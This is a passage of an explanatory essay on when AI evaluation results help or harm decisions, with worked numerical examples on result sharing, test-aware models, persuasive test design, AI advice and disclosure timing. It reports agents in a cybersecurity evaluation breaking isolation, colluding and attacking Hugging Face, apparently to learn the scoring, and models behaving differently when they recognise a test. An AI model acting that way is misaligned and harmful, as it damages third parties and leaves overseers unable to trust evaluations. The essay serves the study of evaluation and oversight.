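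Some results can also be shared with a few people without being made public. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) proposes three tiers for what the British and American AI safety institutes should share with similar institutes abroad.

| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of AI incidents |
| Decide case by case | Detailed evaluation methods, risk forecasts, test results once a model is public |
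| Don't share with the whole network | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, companies' secrets |

Thurnherr warns that leaked results could point competitors or malicious actors towards research they wouldn't otherwise have thought promising, and that detailed methods could help people draw out a model's dangerous abilities. However, pre-release results are also the ones that could give another government time to prepare. The proposal allows sharing the most sensitive information with trusted allies, which would keep some of that benefit. It rates risks and benefits only as high, low or unclear, so it can sort information but can't show whether sharing a particular result is worth the risk.

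### When the test does the damage

A test can also cause harm directly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, that agents meant to be isolated from each other had communicated and that many of them had joined the attack. METR thought the main aim was probably to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

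Good's theorem does not apply to such a test, because running it changed the world. The test also had a cost that was not in its budget, and another company bore part of that cost.

An analyst can include this risk by estimating the chance of an accident. Suppose that a dangerous model might escape during the stronger test, and that an escape would cause a loss of 360, the same as opening a dangerous model instead of restricting it. Without this risk, the test is worth 14.4. If the chance that the model is dangerous is 0.2 and the chance that a dangerous model escapes is q, the expected loss from an escape is 0.2 × q × 360, or 72q. The developer should therefore run the test only if q is below 20%. If an escape would do ten times as much damage, q has to be below 2%.

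Better isolation can make the test worthwhile again. If q is 30%, the expected damage is 21.6 and the test has a net value of −7.2. Isolation that costs 3 and reduces q to 5% would raise the net value to 7.8. But isolation may make the test less realistic and therefore less accurate, for instance if the model can't use the internet as it would after release.

### Models that recognise a test

A test result can mislead because the model behaves differently when it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence of this from AI companies. Anthropic found internal signs that a model recognised a test in about 26% of problems from one coding benchmark and 16% of those from an evaluation of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested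 increased its covert behaviour. This is stronger evidence because it shows that recognising a test affects the behaviour the test measures.

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in tests minus its rate in ordinary use. In their invented example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the developer claims the rate in ordinary use is at most 10%. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 25%. Averaging more test runs would not reveal the difference, so an auditor has to give the model the same tasks both in settings that look like tests and in settings that look like ordinary use.

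In the release example, suppose the developer believes that the stronger test catches 80% of dangerous models, but in fact half of those models recognise the test and behave well, so it catches only 40%. The developer opens every model that the test clears. The test's expected gain is then 0.72 × 40 − 0.12 × 360 = −14.4, whereas the developer expected a gain of 14.4.

The harm comes from the developer's mistake about the test. A developer who knew that the test caught only 40% of dangerous models would restrict the model after either result, so the test would be worth nothing to it. Evidence that is weaker than people believe can therefore lead to worse decisions than no evidence, but interpreting the evidence correctly prevents this. In the race model, information does harm even when everybody interprets it correctly.

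If the developer thinks 80% and 40% are equally likely, it should treat the test as catching 60%, and at that rate the test is again worth nothing. An audit that revealed which figure was right would be worth 0.5 × 14.4 = 7.2. Checking whether models recognise a test can therefore be more valuable than running the test again.

### Results chosen to persuade

People who report results may also want a particular decision. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow studied a sender who designs a test, must report the result honestly, and wants a receiver to choose a certain action.

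Suppose a regulator has the payoffs from the release example and a developer wants permission for open release whatever the risk. The regulator would refuse at the prior 20% chance of danger. The developer's best test design never flags a safe model and catches only 56% of dangerous ones. A clear result lowers the chance of danger to 10%, at which the regulator is willing to allow release. The developer gets permission 89% of the time, compared with 80% if the test were perfect.

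The test leaves the regulator's expected payoff at 60. It does the regulator no harm because the regulator knows how the test works and can ignore it. But if the regulator designed the test, it could gain up to 32.

Hiding results is worse. Suppose the developer runs the stronger test three times, with independent errors, and publishes a clear result if it gets one. A dangerous model has a 49% chance of passing at least once. A regulator that thinks the developer ran the test only once would allow release after a clear result, expecting to gain 14.4, but would lose 3.2 on average. If the regulator knew about the other attempts, it would refuse and lose nothing. It would know about them if developers had to register each test before running it.

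### Advice that replaces a check

Accurate advice can lead to worse decisions if it persuades people to stop checking. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) studies people who receive advice from an AI system and then decide how much more information to buy, such as a doctor who sees a computer's risk score before deciding whether to order tests. The advice always leaves the doctor better off overall, counting the time and money saved on tests, but the treatment decision may be worse.

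Chen and colleagues prove that this can't happen when there are only two possible states and the cost of information depends on how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty, but it can happen with three states. Their result doesn't cover tests with a fixed price and accuracy, so this can happen in the release example too.

Suppose the developer puts the chance of danger at 5%, and the stronger test costs 5. A free AI adviser would answer "low risk" 93% of the time, lowering the developer's estimate to 3%, and "high risk" otherwise, raising it to 30%. The test is worth its price only when the estimate is between 3.1% and 29%, so the developer would run it without the advice but skips it after either answer.

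| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Developer runs the test | Yes | No |
| Chance of opening a dangerous model | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| Expected payoff from the release decision | 90.6 | 85.9 |
| Expected payoff minus cost of testing | 85.6 | 85.9 |

The developer gains 0.3 from the advice, as Good's theorem requires. But if the developer pays for the test and the public bears most of the danger, the public is worse off. Requiring the developer to run the test whatever the adviser says would prevent this.

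### Choosers who plan for the worst

Good's theorem does not cover people who use a range of probabilities instead of a single one when evidence is scarce. One cautious rule is to judge each action by its lowest expected payoff across that range. Under this rule, free information can have negative value.

Suppose a developer is sure that the chance of danger is 8%, so open release is worth 68. It can look at a new indicator that reads high for half of all models, but nobody knows how the indicator relates to danger. The dangerous models might all have high readings or all have low ones, so after either reading the chance of danger could be anything from 0 to 16%. At 16%, open release is worth only 36, so the cautious developer restricts the model whatever the reading and gets 60. Before looking, it would give up as much as 8 in value to avoid seeing the indicator.

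This looks like an argument against the rule. The developer knows in advance that either reading would lead it to restrict the model, yet it prefers open release before it looks. A developer who used a single probability could not have these preferences. A defender of the rule could reply that inventing a relation between the indicator and danger would be dishonest, and that the developer can avoid the problem by committing in advance to ignore the reading.

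In *Value of Partial Information*, Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) use a less extreme rule, which averages over the possibilities and adjusts for how much a person dislikes ambiguity, meaning unknown probabilities. They find that information can still have negative value, depending on the person's attitude to ambiguity. They also cite an experiment in which most of the ambiguity-averse participants behaved as if information had negative value. So the effect is not only theoretical, although people's dislike of information does not prove that avoiding it is wise.

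The practical lesson for AI evaluations is to find out what a new test's scores mean before using them in a cautious decision process. A regulator that assumes the worst about every unfamiliar score might restrict models it would have allowed without the test.

### Limiting the harm

The harms in these examples have different causes, so a remedy for one can make another worse. Testing in private keeps dangerous details from attackers and gives rivals less reason to race. But it also makes selective disclosure easier and hides progress, which makes mutual restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A developer could instead give the full results to a government institute and publish only a summary.

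Keeping a finding secret may not work if the resulting decision reveals it. If outsiders know that a developer has run a perfect test and openly releases every model that passes, they can infer from a restricted release that the model is dangerous. They still don't learn how to misuse it, so secrecy protects the details better than the general finding.

Making commitments before the results arrive helps in several cases. Like the farmers, two developers could agree before testing that if only one of their models proves safe, its owner will compensate the other for holding back. Once the results are in, the developer with the safe model has no reason to make that agreement. Commitments to publish every result, or to run a test whatever an adviser says, also need to be made in advance.

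When a finding is useful to both defenders and attackers, whoever holds it can delay publication until people have fixed the problem. Suppose publishing immediately would give other developers a benefit of 120 and cause a loss of 300. Each month of delay reduces the benefit by 10, because the other developers go without the warning, and reduces the loss by 60, as repairs spread. The loss reaches zero after five months.

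| Delay | Benefit | Loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 300 | −180 |
| 3 months | 90 | 120 | −30 |
| 5 months | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| 8 months | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The best delay is five months. If nobody is repairing the problem, waiting leaves the loss at 300, so the owner should immediately tell the people who can fix it, even if it tells nobody else.
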